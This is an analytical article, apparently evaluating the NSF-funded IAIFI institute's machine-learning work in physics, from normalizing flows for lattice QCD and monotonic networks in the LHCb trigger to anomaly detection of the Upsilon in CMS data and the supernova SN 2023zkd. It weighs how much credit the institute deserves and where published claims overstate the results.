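Michael Albergo, Gurtej Kanwar and Shanahan published the group's first flow in 2019. It proposed configurations of a scalar field in two dimensions, which has one number at each grid point and no gauge symmetry, and each proposal was then accepted or rejected. The autocorrelation time stayed short where the usual samplers slowed down. In March 2020 the group and collaborators, including researchers at DeepMind, released a gauge-equivariant flow for a two-dimensional gauge theory. An extension to SU(N) matrices, which include QCD's SU(3), followed in August 2020, the month the NSF announced IAIFI's first award.

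The central ideas, flows for lattice fields and gauge equivariance, therefore came before the institute. The NSF backed a line of research that was already succeeding. The group then extended it to the real theory, adding quarks in 2021 and producing a first demonstration in four-dimensional QCD in 2022. *Generalizable Equivariant Diffusion Models for Non-Abelian Lattice Gauge Theory*, a paper from November 2026, describes that demonstration as limited to a small volume and relatively strong coupling, which means a coarse grid.

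The group's results in four dimensions were mixed by early 2025. In *Progress in Normalizing Flows for 4d Gauge Theories*, Abbott, Boyda and colleagues (2025) tested a design that lets each layer learn which loops to change instead of always changing the smallest ones. They trained two 192-layer flows, identical except for this design, on a grid of 4⁴ points without quarks. The new design reached an effective sample size (ESS) of almost 80%, compared with about 20% for the old one.

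That is a large improvement, but on a very easy problem. The grid had only 256 points, and the coupling parameter β, which rises as the grid gets finer, was 2. The coarsest grid in Bonanno's comparison, at 0.10 fm, has a β of 5.95. Most of the paper's authors list IAIFI as an affiliation, and the paper acknowledges both the institute's cooperative agreement and the Department of Energy, which funds several of them. IAIFI can therefore claim only part of the credit for the four-dimensional work.

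### The problem of volume

Tests on small grids can overstate how well a flow will work on large ones, and *Evaluating generative samplers for lattice field theory by scale* (2026) explains why. If the flow makes a slight error in every region of the grid, the logarithm of the weight is a sum of many nearly independent errors, and its variance grows in proportion to the volume. When the logarithm follows a bell curve with variance σ², the ESS is exp(−σ²), so the ESS falls exponentially as the volume grows.

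If a flow has an ESS of 80% on a 4⁴ grid, the rule gives an ESS of 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, on an 8⁴ grid, which has 16 times the volume. On a 16⁴ grid the ESS is 0.8²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻²⁵, and no computer could draw enough samples to make up for that. These estimates assume that the physicist reuses the same flow without improving it. A bigger network with more training would do better, but the computation needed for training has also grown steeply with the size of the grid.

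Training a flow takes computation before sampling begins, and the standard sampler needs little of this initial computation. A flow can therefore save computation overall only if the physicist needs enough samples. Kanwar and colleagues describe a break-even number of configurations, beyond which the computation saved in sampling exceeds the computation used in training. If the computation needed for training grows faster than the savings, the break-even number becomes too large to reach.

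### Using flows to compare nearby theories

Shanahan's group has found one way around the problem by using the flow for an easier task. Many quantities in QCD measure how something responds to a small change in the theory. One example is the share of momentum that gluons carry in a pion, the lightest particle made of quarks. Physicists can calculate this share by adding a small term with strength λ to the action and seeing how the pion's mass changes.

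Simulating both versions of the theory separately and subtracting the results gives mostly noise, because the difference is tiny and the noise in the two simulations is independent. A flow can instead convert each configuration of the first version into a matching configuration of the second, so the two sets are correlated and most of the noise cancels. Because the two versions are nearly the same, the flow only has to learn a small correction.

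In their 2025 paper, Abbott and colleagues tried this on a grid of 12³ × 24 points, with 10,000 configurations and two types of quark. The errors were two to three times smaller than with an established method, so the flow needed five to ten times fewer configurations for the same precision.

Their reported computing times are consistent with their stated break-even point of 4,000 configurations. Producing and measuring a configuration took 0.34 GPU-hours with the ordinary method and about 0.56 with the flow, which adds extra steps. They put training at 4,608 GPU-hours, although the eight days on 16 processors that they also report would come to 3,072. With the higher figure, 4,000 configurations from the flow take about 6,850 GPU-hours, including training. At the low end of the claimed saving, the ordinary method would need 20,000 configurations to match that, which would take about 6,800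 GPU-hours. At the 10,000 configurations they used, the flow needed at least 40% less computing time.

A larger study, *Variance reduction in lattice QCD observables via normalizing flows* (Abbott, Boyda and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026, also with IAIFI funding. They trained flows on tiny grids and used them on grids of up to 16³ × 32 points. They argue that volume doesn't hurt this method in the same way, because the noise grows in proportion to the volume both with and without the flow, so the ratio stays the same. Their measurements in a theory without quarks support this, with a roughly constant gain as the grid grew from 4 to 16 points across.

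| Quantity | Reduction in variance | Cost for equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gluons' share of the pion's momentum, with quarks | About 10 times | About 8 times cheaper |
| Glueball signal, with quarks | About 10 times | About equal |
| Glueball signal, without quarks | About 50 times | About 5 times dearer |

A glueball is a particle made only of gluons. The flow did worst on computing time where it reduced the noise most, because simulations without quarks run so quickly that the flow takes up most of the total time. The glueball calculation also applies the flow once for each time step of the grid, while the pion calculation applies it once per configuration. Still, reducing the variance can be useful even when the total computing time stays the same, because research groups store and share large sets of configurations. A method that gets more out of an existing set reduces the need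 for storage and new simulations.

The pion result is the best evidence so far that a flow can reduce the computing needed for QCD, and it comes with an honest account of the computing used. The setting was still easier than a real calculation. The simulated pion had a mass of about 540 MeV, almost four times the real one, and heavier quarks take less computing to simulate. The grid was only about 1.6 fm across. Kanwar and colleagues mention 50⁴ points as a typical size for lattice QCD, nearly 50 times as many as this grid had.

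### Mixing flows with ordinary sampling

Bonanno's group, which is in Europe and outside IAIFI, combines a flow with ordinary updates. Its stochastic normalizing flow starts with a grid that has a small gap in its boundary, through which topological charge can enter and leave. The computer closes the gap in hundreds of steps. At each step, a learned transformation adjusts the links near the gap, and ordinary updates then let the field settle. A weight based on the total change in the action corrects for closing the gap too quickly, so the final averages are also exact.

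This method scales better with volume because the flow changes only the region around the gap. The researchers trained the flow on a 16⁴ grid and reused it on grids from 30⁴ to 50⁴ points, where the method was about three times as efficient as closing the gap without the learned part. The ESS stayed between 34% and 40% as the spacing a shrank to 0.03 fm, and the computation required grew as about a⁻³·⁶, compared with a⁻⁷ for the standard sampler.

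The computation each method needs grows at such different rates that the flow must eventually need less than the standard sampler. Bonanno and colleagues say that the flow needs more down to a spacing of about 0.048 fm and probably less below 0.038 fm. The second claim is an extrapolation, because the finest spacing where they ran both methods was 0.039 fm. Their figures there work out to about 12,300 updates per independent sample for the flow and 8,500 for the standard sampler, with an uncertainty of about 4,200 on the latter, so the two are equal within the error. The simulations also left out quarks, which would make every update take much more computation.

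Parallel tempering on boundary conditions, which uses no machine learning, has already gone further. It runs many copies of the grid at once, with gaps that range from fully open to fully closed, and lets neighboring copies swap configurations. *Unfreezing topology using out-of-equilibrium replica exchanges* (Bonanno, Bulgarelli and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the method has worked at grid spacings down to about 0.02 fm, both with and without quarks. The paper also reports that making the swaps gradual reduces the total computation by at least 40%, though so far only in a two-dimensional test model. On a fine grid, a flow would have to outperform parallel tempering as well as Hybrid Monte Carlo.

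### The position in November 2026

Normalizing flows have not yet sped up any large production calculation in QCD by generating its configurations. In their November paper, Bonanno and colleagues write that training costs have kept flows out of state-of-the-art, large-scale calculations in four dimensions. *Towards Precision-Controlled Partonic Structures from First Principles*, published a month earlier, calls fully replacing Hybrid Monte Carlo at such sizes "an open challenge". In their review, Kanwar and colleagues say that as of late 2025 no machine-learning method of this exact kind was the default at any stage of large lattice calculations. Kanwar and Shanahan, two of the review's four authors, helped invent the flows, so they had reason to report a success if there was one.

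Some of the delay comes from software. AI researchers mostly write in Python with a few standard toolkits, while lattice physicists have spent decades tuning their own programs for supercomputers. Neither kind of software suits gauge-equivariant networks well, and getting such a network to run efficiently across thousands of processors takes serious engineering. An institute that can employ people for years should be well placed to do that engineering, although such work leads to fewer papers than designing a new architecture.

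Diffusion models, the method behind many image generators, are at an earlier stage. They learn to remove noise from examples step by step. In *Sampling non-abelian lattice gauge theories with diffusion models*, Ranner, Aarts and colleagues (2026) got accurate results on a two-dimensional 16² grid and gave a first demonstration for SU(3) on a 4⁴ grid. They say performance on realistic lattice QCD is still unclear. Training the two-dimensional model also took 100,000 configurations from Hybrid Monte Carlo, a drawback for a method meant to replace it.

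### From lattice flows to stochastic interpolants

The work on lattice flows has had a larger effect outside physics, through Albergo. In September 2022, he and the mathematician Eric Vanden-Eijnden, both then at New York University, introduced stochastic interpolants, a simpler way to train a flow when examples are available. Albergo later held an IAIFI fellowship.

The method connects a sample of noise x₀ to a real example x₁, such as a photograph, by a path. The simplest is a straight line,

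x(t) = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁,

where t runs from 0 to 1. Along this line the velocity is always x₁ − x₀. Many such lines pass close to any given point, each with its own velocity, and a network b(x, t) learns their average by minimizing the mean of |b(x(t), t) − (x₁ − x₀)|². To make a new image, the computer starts from fresh noise and follows dx/dt = b(x, t) from t = 0 to t = 1. A more general version, which the two published with Nicholas Boffi in 2023, adds extra noise γ(t)z in the middle of the path, where z is random and γ is zero at both ends.

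Training earlier continuous flows required following the whole motion and tracking the density along it at every step. With an interpolant, the computer picks a random pair and a random time and compares two velocities, which takes far less computation. In October 2022, researchers at Meta published flow matching, which has essentially the same training rule. Another group had proposed the closely related rectified flow in September. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 now use this family of methods. Several groups reached the idea within weeks of each other, so image generators would very likely have had it without the work on lattice QCD.

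IAIFI deserves only limited credit, because the method came from New York University and Albergo's first work on flows came before the institute opened. The connection is better evidence for IAIFI's premise, that methods physicists develop for their own problems can be useful in AI generally, than for the effect of the NSF's funding.

Interpolants don't transfer directly back to the lattice, because they need examples from the target distribution, which lattice physicists don't have. In 2024, Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden proposed NETS, a method that needs only the action. It starts with samples from a distribution that is easy to sample and slowly changes the action to the one the physicist wants. A learned velocity moves the samples along, and weights correct any remaining error. With a perfect velocity, all the weights would be equal and the ESS would be 1. Kanwar and colleagues include NETS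 among the promising approaches for lattice fields.

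## Sorting and searching collisions at the Large Hadron Collider

Experimenters at the LHC have far more data than they can keep, whereas lattice physicists struggle to produce enough. Bunches of protons cross inside each large LHC detector 40 million times a second. The sensors produce over 100 terabytes a second, or more than a billion terabytes a year (Kitouni, Nolte and Williams, 2021, *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*). Custom electronics remove most of this, but would still leave about 100 million terabytes a year to store. Each experiment therefore has a trigger, a system that decides within moments which crossings to record. Rejected crossings are lost permanently, so a poor trigger can cause physicists to miss a discovery.

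The LHCb experiment studies particles that contain a beauty or charm quark. It produces about 100 kilobytes of data per crossing, or 4 terabytes a second at 40 million crossings a second, according to *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025). LHC triggers usually start with simple rules in custom electronics, but the collider produces too many beauty and charm particles for such rules to work. LHCb therefore removed its electronic stage for Run 3, the data-taking period from 2022 to 2026, and ran the whole trigger in software.

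About 30 million crossings a second contain a visible collision. The first stage partly reconstructs the particles' tracks on graphics processors (GPUs) and keeps about one million crossings. The second stage fully reconstructs those on ordinary processors and keeps about 100,000, or one in 300 of the original crossings. Delaney, Schulte and colleagues (2023) report in *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* that LHCb then stores 10 gigabytes a second. In *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks*, Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues (2026) report a speed test in which one GPU processed 78,000 crossings a second in the first stage. At that speed, LHCb would need nearly 400 GPUs.

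### A score that cannot fall

Beauty and charm particles typically travel about a centimeter before they decay. The tracks of their decay products meet away from the collision, at a point called the decay vertex. The products also tend to have a large transverse momentum (momentum at right angles to the beam). For LHCb's first stage, Ouail Kitouni, Niklas Nolte and Mike Williams built a small neural network that scores pairs of tracks on these properties. It uses four inputs: the pair's total transverse momentum, how badly the tracks fit the collision point, how well they fit a common vertex, and the distance between the vertex and the collision relative to the measurement error.

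An ordinary network trained for this task handles extreme cases badly. Some particles hit the detector and create new ones far from the collision. The software also sometimes connects unrelated signals into a false track, which can appear to have very high momentum. In the simulated training data, the most displaced vertices mostly come from such backgrounds, so the network learns to reject highly displaced vertices.

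That answer fits the training data but is bad for physics, because the longest-lived beauty particles are often the most useful to study, and several theories of dark matter predict new particles that resemble them but live even longer. Since no training set can include examples of every undiscovered particle, Kitouni and his colleagues made the score monotonic in displacement and momentum, meaning that an increase in either, with everything else equal, never lowers the score.

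They start with a network g whose output can't change too quickly. For any two sets of inputs x and y,

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ λ Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|.

The number λ is a Lipschitz constant, and the inequality keeps the slope of g in each input between −λ and λ. They then add λ times each input for which the score must not fall:

f(x) = g(x) + λ Σ xᵢ, summed over the chosen inputs.

The slope of f in a chosen input is the slope of g plus λ. Since the slope of g lies between −λ and λ, the slope of f lies between 0 and 2λ. For example, if λ = 1 and the trained g has a slope of −0.7 in the displacement at some point, increasing the displacement by 0.1 lowers g by 0.07 and raises the added term by 0.1. The score rises by 0.03, so its slope is 0.3. Where g falls as steeply as the bound allows, with a slope of −1, f is flat. The limits on f's slope hold for every possible input, including values far outside the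 training data, so nobody has to check them by testing.

The bound on g comes from limiting its weights, the parameters that multiply the numbers passing between layers. After each training step, the computer adds up the sizes of the weights leading out of each node and shrinks them if the total is above a limit. For a network of three layers with λ = 2, the limit is about 1.26 per layer, because 1.26³ is about 2.

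Many of the curved functions usually used between layers flatten part of their input, which reduces the slope at every layer, so g could hardly reach the steep slopes it needs for f to be flat. The designers instead have each layer sort its numbers by size, an operation that isn't linear but doesn't shrink any slope. In a later version, *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023) also explain why the inequality adds up the separate changes |xᵢ − yᵢ| instead of using ordinary straight-line distance. With straight-line distance, g could not have a slope of −λ in two inputs at once, so f could never be flat in both.

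The bound also limits the effect of a badly calibrated detector. With λ = 1, an error of 0.01 in one input changes the score by at most 0.02.

In a simplified simulation with two inputs, the monotonic networks lost a few percent of the beauty and charm decays overall, but their efficiency (the share of real decays they kept) stayed nearly constant for lifetimes above a few picoseconds, while the ordinary network's fell. The full version did slightly worse than an unconstrained network on a set of 24 beauty and 17 charm decays. Kitouni and colleagues think the real loss in performance is negligible, because the comparison assumes the simulated training data are perfect.

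Decision trees, which LHCb used before, can follow the same rule and so provide the same guarantee. In the two-input test, they also kept the long-lived decays. But a tree's score changes in jumps, which can cause jumps in efficiency that are difficult to correct for in later measurements. The neural network's score changes smoothly, and the network ran four times faster on LHCb's GPUs than the trees it replaced.

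IAIFI can claim more credit for this work than for the lattice flows. All three inventors listed the institute as their affiliation, they did the work during the first phase, and their paper acknowledges IAIFI's grant and one other NSF grant. But Williams already knew the problem well, having helped design the earlier decision trees in 2013.

### The trigger in real data-taking

LHCb adopted the network as its main selection algorithm and was using it to collect data in 2022. According to *An Automated Bandwidth Division for the LHCb Upgrade Trigger* (2025), two general selections, one for single tracks and one for pairs, produce most of the first stage's output. In the second stage, larger monotonic networks with four hidden layers select beauty decays, and these selections account for most of the data that stage sends to storage. The *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at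 the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) rates these larger networks better than the decision trees used in the previous run.

The networks have therefore worked reliably enough to choose much of what LHCb recorded in Run 3. It is less certain how many interesting decays they missed, because their developers measured efficiency on simulated collisions. *A framework and implementation for data-driven trigger efficiency estimation at LHCb* (2025) describes how LHCb can also estimate efficiency from real data. In outline, physicists take crossings that the trigger kept because of some other particle and count how often the decay of interest would have passed the trigger on its own.

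Run 3 also exposed a weakness in the guarantee. In *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes*, Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues (2026) report that the average number of visible collisions per crossing rose from 1.1 in earlier runs to 5.3. With so many collisions, the software sometimes combines tracks from two of them into one vertex, which looks like the decay of a very long-lived particle. These false vertices are the largest group at long lifetimes, so training can lower both their scores and those of real long-lived particles.

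The mathematical guarantee still holds, but it covers a narrower case than physicists need. Under it, the score won't fall when one chosen input rises and the others stay fixed. Lifetime isn't itself an input, however, and when a particle lives longer, several inputs change together. The score may then fall because of changes in inputs that the guarantee doesn't cover. Delaney and colleagues had already seen a small drop of this kind in 2023, although their monotonic network still kept more highly displaced decays than an unconstrained one.

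Albrecht's group measured the drop with simulated decays of B mesons, a common type of beauty particle. Above 4 picoseconds, the efficiency of the two-track network fell by about 2.5 percentage points per extra picosecond. Only about 7% of B mesons live that long, but physicists need them to measure how decays vary with time. Adding a penalty to the loss for scores that depend on lifetime reduced the fall to about 1.1 points. For the three-track network, the penalty reduced the fall from 2.2 points to 0.7, with an uncertainty of 0.55. The group tested this remedy only in simulation. They acknowledge German, Polish and European Union funding as well as IAIFI's grant, so IAIFI shares the credit for the later trigger work with many others.

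LHCb now also uses networks with bounded slopes to identify muons and electrons in the first stage. Each has only about 500 parameters. Below 6 GeV, the electron network identified 69% of simulated electrons, compared with 12% for the previous method at the same rate of false identifications. To test the effect of the bound, Casais Vidal and colleagues trained otherwise identical networks without an effective limit. Both kinds performed equally well under normal conditions. When the researchers shifted two muon detectors 20 millimeters in opposite directions, the bounded network identified 83% of muons and the unconstrained one 75%. However, LHCb doesn't expect shifts nearly that large, and small distortions barely affected either network. The bounded networks have run stably in the real trigger, but these percentages all come from simulation.

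### Finding the Upsilon again

Physicists then search the recorded collisions for new particles, often by looking for a bump in a chart. If a particle decays into two muons, they can calculate its mass from the muons' energies and directions. When they chart the number of muon pairs at each mass, the particle's decays form a bump at its mass, on top of a smooth background of unrelated pairs.

Physicists express the strength of a bump in standard deviations (σ). Each value corresponds to the probability that background alone would produce an excess at least as large, which is about 5% for 1.6σ, 1 in 740 for 3σ, and 1 in 3.5 million for 5σ, the usual threshold for claiming a discovery. With large numbers of events, the significance is roughly the excess divided by the square root of the expected background. For example, 200 decays of a new particle on a background of 10,000 events give a significance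 of 200/100, or 2σ. If a cut removes 95% of the background and keeps 60% of the decays, it leaves 120 decays on a background of 500, and the significance rises to about 5.4σ. It is hard to find such a cut without knowing what the new particle looks like.

One approach is anomaly detection, in which physicists search for events unlike the expected background without specifying in advance what those events look like. *Isolating Unisolated Upsilons with Anomaly Detection in CMS Open Data* (Gambhir, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach on a known particle, the Upsilon, which consists of a beauty quark and its antiquark. The Upsilon has a mass of about 10 GeV and comes in three main versions with slightly different masses. The team used public data that CMS, one of the LHC's two large general-purpose experiments, recorded in 2016.

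The Upsilon is easy to see in the full data, at 28σ. The team made the search harder by keeping only the muons that most searches throw away, those with many other particles close by. In this sample, the mass chart alone gave a significance of 1.6σ. No one had published a study of such Upsilons before.

They used a method called CATHODE, which Nachman and other physicists had introduced in 2021. They chose a signal region of muon-pair masses from 9.0 to 10.6 GeV, wide enough for all three versions of the Upsilon, and sidebands from 5.0 to 9.0 GeV and from 10.6 to 16.0 GeV, where they expected only background. Besides its mass, they described each muon pair by its combined transverse momentum and the distance by which each muon's track misses the collision point.

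The team then trained normalizing flows, the same type of network that Shanahan's group uses for lattice QCD, on data from the neighboring masses, or sidebands, to learn the background. The flows learned how the three features are distributed at each mass. If the background changes smoothly with mass, they can also interpolate between the sidebands to generate artificial background events for the signal region. The team therefore needed no simulation of the Upsilon or the background.

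They then trained a decision-tree classifier to tell the real events in the signal region from the artificial ones. If the region held only background, the two sets would look alike and the classifier would have nothing to learn, but a particle's signal in the real data would make them differ. The team withheld the mass from the classifier and split the data into five parts so that no classifier scored events it had been trained on.

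The classifier's score z estimates the density of real events divided by the combined density of real and artificial ones. If a fraction μ of the real events are signal, then

z/(1 − z) = μℓ + (1 − μ),

where ℓ is the ratio of signal density to background density at that point. For example, with μ = 2% and z = 0.6, the left side is 1.5 and ℓ is 26. Signal is then 26 times as dense there, relative to its total, as background is. Ranking events by z gives the same order as ranking them by ℓ, so the method can pick out the most signal-like events even when μ is unknown.

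Finally, the team kept the events with the highest scores, fitted a smooth curve to the sidebands, and compared the number of events in the signal region with the curve. The significance was highest, at 5.7σ, when they kept 7.5% of the background. Weighting each event by ℓ instead of keeping or rejecting it used more of the information and raised the significance to 6.4σ.

| Analysis | Significance of the Upsilon |
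|---|---|
| Mass only | 1.6σ |
| Best cut on one feature | 4.1σ |
| Best of 100 combined cuts on momentum and track distance | 5.5σ |
| Cut on the classifier's score | 5.7σ |
| Events weighted by the classifier | 6.4σ |

The 4.1σ result is a weak comparison because it came from a cut on one feature, the track distance of the higher-momentum muon, while the classifier used three. The combined cuts are a better comparison, and they came close to the classifier. But the team tried them afterward, when they already knew which events the classifier favored, and didn't correct the 5.5σ for having tried 100 combinations. So the classifier's main advantage was finding a good selection by itself, since a physicist who already knew where to cut could do nearly as well by hand.

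### False peaks and many places to look

A method that sharpens real bumps might also create false ones. The team tested for this with pairs of muons of the same electric charge. An Upsilon is neutral, so it decays to one positive and one negative muon. Earlier experiments also make a doubly charged particle at this mass very unlikely, so the same analysis should find no signal in the same-sign pairs. None of the cuts gave more than 2.4σ, and the weighted version gave 1.6σ.

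The team also applied the classifier from the opposite-sign data to the same-sign pairs, and again no peak appeared. This evidence is good but incomplete, because the two samples have different backgrounds. About half of the opposite-sign background comes from a process that makes muon pairs directly. That process produces no same-sign pairs, so a false peak that came from it would not show up in the same-sign control sample.

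Some other choices of features produced false peaks. If the features indirectly reveal a pair's mass, the classifier can learn to select masses in the signal region, and background alone then forms a bump. Gambhir and colleagues had not met this problem in earlier work on simulated data. They chose their three features because these avoided it and brought out the Upsilon well. Physicists searching for an unknown particle couldn't use the second criterion.

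They checked the statistics with 1,000 artificial datasets that contained only background, and the results followed the expected distribution up to at least 3σ. Background alone should reach 3σ only once or twice in 1,000 datasets, so this check can't test much beyond that level. The exact figure of 6.4σ therefore depends on the standard formula staying accurate at much higher significance. Other fitting curves and bin widths still gave more than 5σ.

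The rediscovery shows that the method can find a real particle in real detector data without a simulation to guide it, but not that it would have found the particle if nobody had known about it. The team placed the signal region at the Upsilon's known mass. In a search for something new, physicists would have to try many masses, and each one would be another chance for a background fluctuation to look like a signal. With 100 independent regions, they should expect about five excesses of 1.6σ or more from background alone, and the chance of at least one above 3σ is about 13%. Correcting for this look-elsewhere effect reduces a 5σ result somewhere among the 100 to about 4σ. Trying different features adds more chances for a false signal.

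Gambhir and colleagues planned to scan the whole range of muon-pair masses for new particles. CMS and ATLAS, the other general-purpose experiment, had already used machine-learning anomaly detection to search for new particles in jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce. Neither had found a significant excess by February 2025, and nobody has announced a new particle found this way since. Searching is also harder here than in astronomy because a single odd collision proves almost nothing, while one strange astronomical object can justify a closer look.

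The Upsilon data have become a practical test for new methods. The team published its selection and code, and *Foundation model for particle collision data analysis* (2026) uses CMS's 2016 two-muon data for its own test of anomaly detection. IAIFI shares credit for the search. Gambhir and Thaler belong to the institute, while Mastandrea and Nachman work in Berkeley, and the Department of Energy and the Simons and Templeton foundations also funded the work.

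### Training data for future triggers

Searches can't find particles in crossings that the trigger has discarded. CMS has two anomaly-detection triggers, AXOL1TL and CICADA, meant to keep unusual crossings that the standard rules would miss. Choosing which crossings to keep will get harder after the LHC's next upgrade, which will raise the average number of collisions per crossing to about 200. The first stage of the CMS trigger will then have to reduce 40 million crossings a second to 750,000, with 12.5 microseconds to decide on each one. Any one algorithm will get only a few of those microseconds.

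COLLIDE-2V, the simulated dataset for which three IAIFI researchers won the MIT prize in October 2026, is for developing such triggers. It covers more than 50 types of collision under the conditions of the upgraded LHC. It has two views of each event, hence "2V". One is the full reconstruction that physicists use, and the other is the version available to the trigger, with fewer and less precise tracks. A researcher can therefore train a fast, simple network on the trigger view to match the output of a large network that uses the full reconstruction. The dataset's creators also suggest using it to train general-purpose collision models, speed up simulations and develop anomaly detection.

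IAIFI says the dataset contains one billion collisions, but the creators' own description, *COLLIDE-2V* (2025), gives about 750 million events and 50 terabytes, and papers from later in 2026 use the smaller number. The larger total may include events the creators added later. *COLLIDE-2V* calls the dataset public, but *OmniX* (2026), a model trained partly on it, used a copy obtained directly from the creators. That copy differs from the million-event sample on the website Hugging Face.

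The funding entry in the dataset's record lists only the Schmidt Family Foundation. It doesn't list IAIFI or A3D3, a separate NSF-funded institute for fast AI in science to which the prizewinner Phil Harris also belongs. The dataset's creators include three people affiliated with IAIFI and physicists at other institutions, such as Benedikt Maier of Imperial College London. The public record doesn't show how much of the work IAIFI's grant paid for.

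Other groups are already using the data. *Contrastive Learning for Interpretable Anomaly Detection at Collider Experiments* (2026) trains and tests its method on the fully reconstructed view. Maier and his colleagues used both views for a trigger network, which they describe in *Real-time event-level zero-shot learning at 150 ns* (Rozanov, Laatu and colleagues, 2026). They trained a network of 623,296 parameters on the fully reconstructed view of 25 known processes, then trained one of 7,512 parameters to reproduce the larger network's output using the trigger's view. The small network takes 147 nanoseconds on a trigger chip.

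When set to let through 1% of ordinary collisions, the small network kept 88% of the events in a typical sample of hypothetical new physics. It was tested on 52 such samples, none of which it had seen in training. A simple rule based on total transverse momentum kept 75%. The small network kept 85% when trained without the large one, so the large network added three percentage points. The 1% setting is also loose for a real trigger, because it would pass a few hundred thousand ordinary crossings a second, a large part of the 750,000 that CMS can accept from all its algorithms together.

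The network did worst on events with few particles. It kept only 2% of Upsilon decays to pairs of muons or electrons, so CMS would still need its dedicated muon triggers to record the Upsilon, the particle that Gambhir's team recovered.

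## Finding rare events in telescope and gravitational-wave data

In its announcement of the renewal, MIT News credited IAIFI with using machine learning to uncover new cosmic phenomena and make LIGO more sensitive. The supernova SN 2023zkd is a good test of the first claim, and the search program Aframe of the second.

Astronomers have to find a strange event quickly if they are to point more telescopes at it before it ends. The Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF), a survey camera in California, photographs the northern sky every two nights and sends out an alert when something changes. Astronomers can then take a spectrum, which splits light by wavelength and shows what the gas is made of and how fast it moves. They do this for only about a tenth of the explosions and other short-lived events that surveys find. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile will find so many more events that the share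 is likely to fall to about 1%.

### How software flagged the supernova

ZTF discovered SN 2023zkd on July 7, 2023, in a small galaxy that Astronomy (2025) puts 730 million light-years away. On January 18, 2024, a program called LAISS (Lightcurve Anomaly Identification and Similarity Search) flagged it as unusual.

*Anomaly Detection and Approximate Similarity Searches of Transients in Real-time Data Streams* (Aleo, Engel and colleagues, 2024) describes LAISS, which reduces each object to 120 numbers, or features. Of these, 62 describe the light curve (brightness over time) and 58 describe the host galaxy, including its color and the explosion's distance from its center. LAISS then runs the features through a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees each trained on a different random sample of the training data. If at least half the trees classify the object as an anomaly, an astronomer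 takes a look.

The team trained the forest on events that astronomers had already classified from spectra. It treated common supernovae as normal and seven rarer types as anomalies. Some rare types had only nine training examples, so the team made artificial examples by interpolating between the real ones.

LAISS therefore needs labeled examples of rare events, unlike the method that recovered the Upsilon. One of its seven rare types was the IIn supernova, in which the exploding star runs into gas it shed earlier. Astronomers later classified SN 2023zkd as a IIn, so LAISS probably detected its resemblance to a known rare type rather than anything unprecedented about it.

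Gagliano, Villar and colleagues (2025) analyzed the object in *Evidence for an Instability-induced Binary Merger*. Alexander Gagliano was an IAIFI fellow, and Ashley Villar is an astronomer at Harvard. To find which features had raised the score, the team estimated Shapley values, which measure each feature's average effect on the result when it is added to different combinations of the others. The slope of a straight line fitted to the brightness in ZTF's green and red filters had raised the score most. The supernova was fading unusually after its first peak, probably because a strong hydrogen line sustained its brightness in one filter.

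LAISS flagged the supernova more than six months after its discovery, although it was behind the Sun for 93 of those days. The flag came about five weeks after the first observed peak and nearly seven months before the second, which turned out to be the supernova's strangest feature. LAISS had no information about a second peak or a black hole, but its flag alerted astronomers that the object was worth some telescope time.

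The observing log in the preprint by Gagliano and colleagues shows more modest follow-up than the immediate and widespread response to the alert that Astronomy reported. The team took its first spectrum on March 17, two months after the flag. The other 11 spectra date from July 13 or later, when the supernova was brightening again, and the earliest of those was a public spectrum from another group.

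The March spectrum was still valuable because it showed helium moving much faster than most of the hydrogen, the first sign that the star had shed two different kinds of gas. In *Spotify-like AI helps discover never-before-seen supernova*, Gagliano told Live Science that the team would have missed the early signs of a disk and a black hole companion if they had waited for a human to flag the object. The claim is plausible for the March spectrum, since no one else took a spectrum for another four months, but astronomers would probably have noticed the second peak anyway.

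### The case for a black hole

The astronomers then checked old survey images and found that the source had been glowing for about four years before its discovery and had brightened steadily in the last year. After discovery it peaked twice, 240 days apart, at nearly the same brightness. The spectra pointed to helium-rich gas leaving the star's poles at 1,000 to 2,000 kilometers a second and hydrogen-rich gas moving at about 400 kilometers a second around its equator. The team estimated from models of the light that the explosion had hit five to six solar masses of gas, which the star had thrown off in two episodes during the preceding four years.

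Their preferred explanation is that a star born with at least 30 times the Sun's mass was orbiting a black hole of about 10 solar masses. Gas flowing from the star to the black hole produced the early glow. The two spiraled together, and the star exploded as they merged.

The main argument for a black hole is the brightness of that early glow, about 10⁴¹ ergs a second. An object held together by gravity normally can't shine much above its Eddington limit, where the pressure of its own light starts to push gas away. The limit is roughly 10³⁸ ergs a second per solar mass, or 10³⁹ for a star of 10 solar masses. The glow was about 100 times brighter than that, and it lasted for years. A black hole of the same mass has the same limit, but gas falling into it can shine far above the limit, particularly if the light escapes in some directions more than others.

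The main alternative is a single unstable star. Luminous blue variables, a type of massive star, have outbursts that can also produce slow gas around the equator and fast gas at the poles. Gagliano and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely because the early glow was three magnitudes, or about 16 times, brighter than the brightest recorded outburst of the relevant kind. They could not rule out a luminous blue variable with a companion. They also could not tell whether the early glow was steady or came from two separate eruptions, because the light they measured was too faint.

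Universe Today's *A Distant Star Explodes While Swallowing Its Black Hole Companion* mentions another possible explanation, in which the black hole tore the star apart before it could explode and the debris produced the light. If this is right, the black hole did not set off a supernova.

In the statement from UC Santa Cruz (2025), Gagliano said the analysis "shows" that an encounter with a black hole sparked the blast. The team was more careful in the paper, where it called a merger the explanation "most consistent" with the data. In the preprint, it asked for more observations to confirm that the star had a companion and that its core had collapsed. There is good evidence that the star was interacting with another star or a black hole, but the evidence that the companion was a black hole is indirect, and the evidence that it triggered the explosion is weaker still.

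IAIFI presents the result on its research site as work by a team led by Gagliano. That is fair for the analysis, since the paper acknowledges the institute's first-phase grant. But LAISS was more of a shared effort, led by Patrick Aleo of the University of Illinois, with Gagliano and Villar among many co-authors. It uses software Gagliano published in 2021 to match each explosion to its galaxy.

### Searching LIGO's data for mergers

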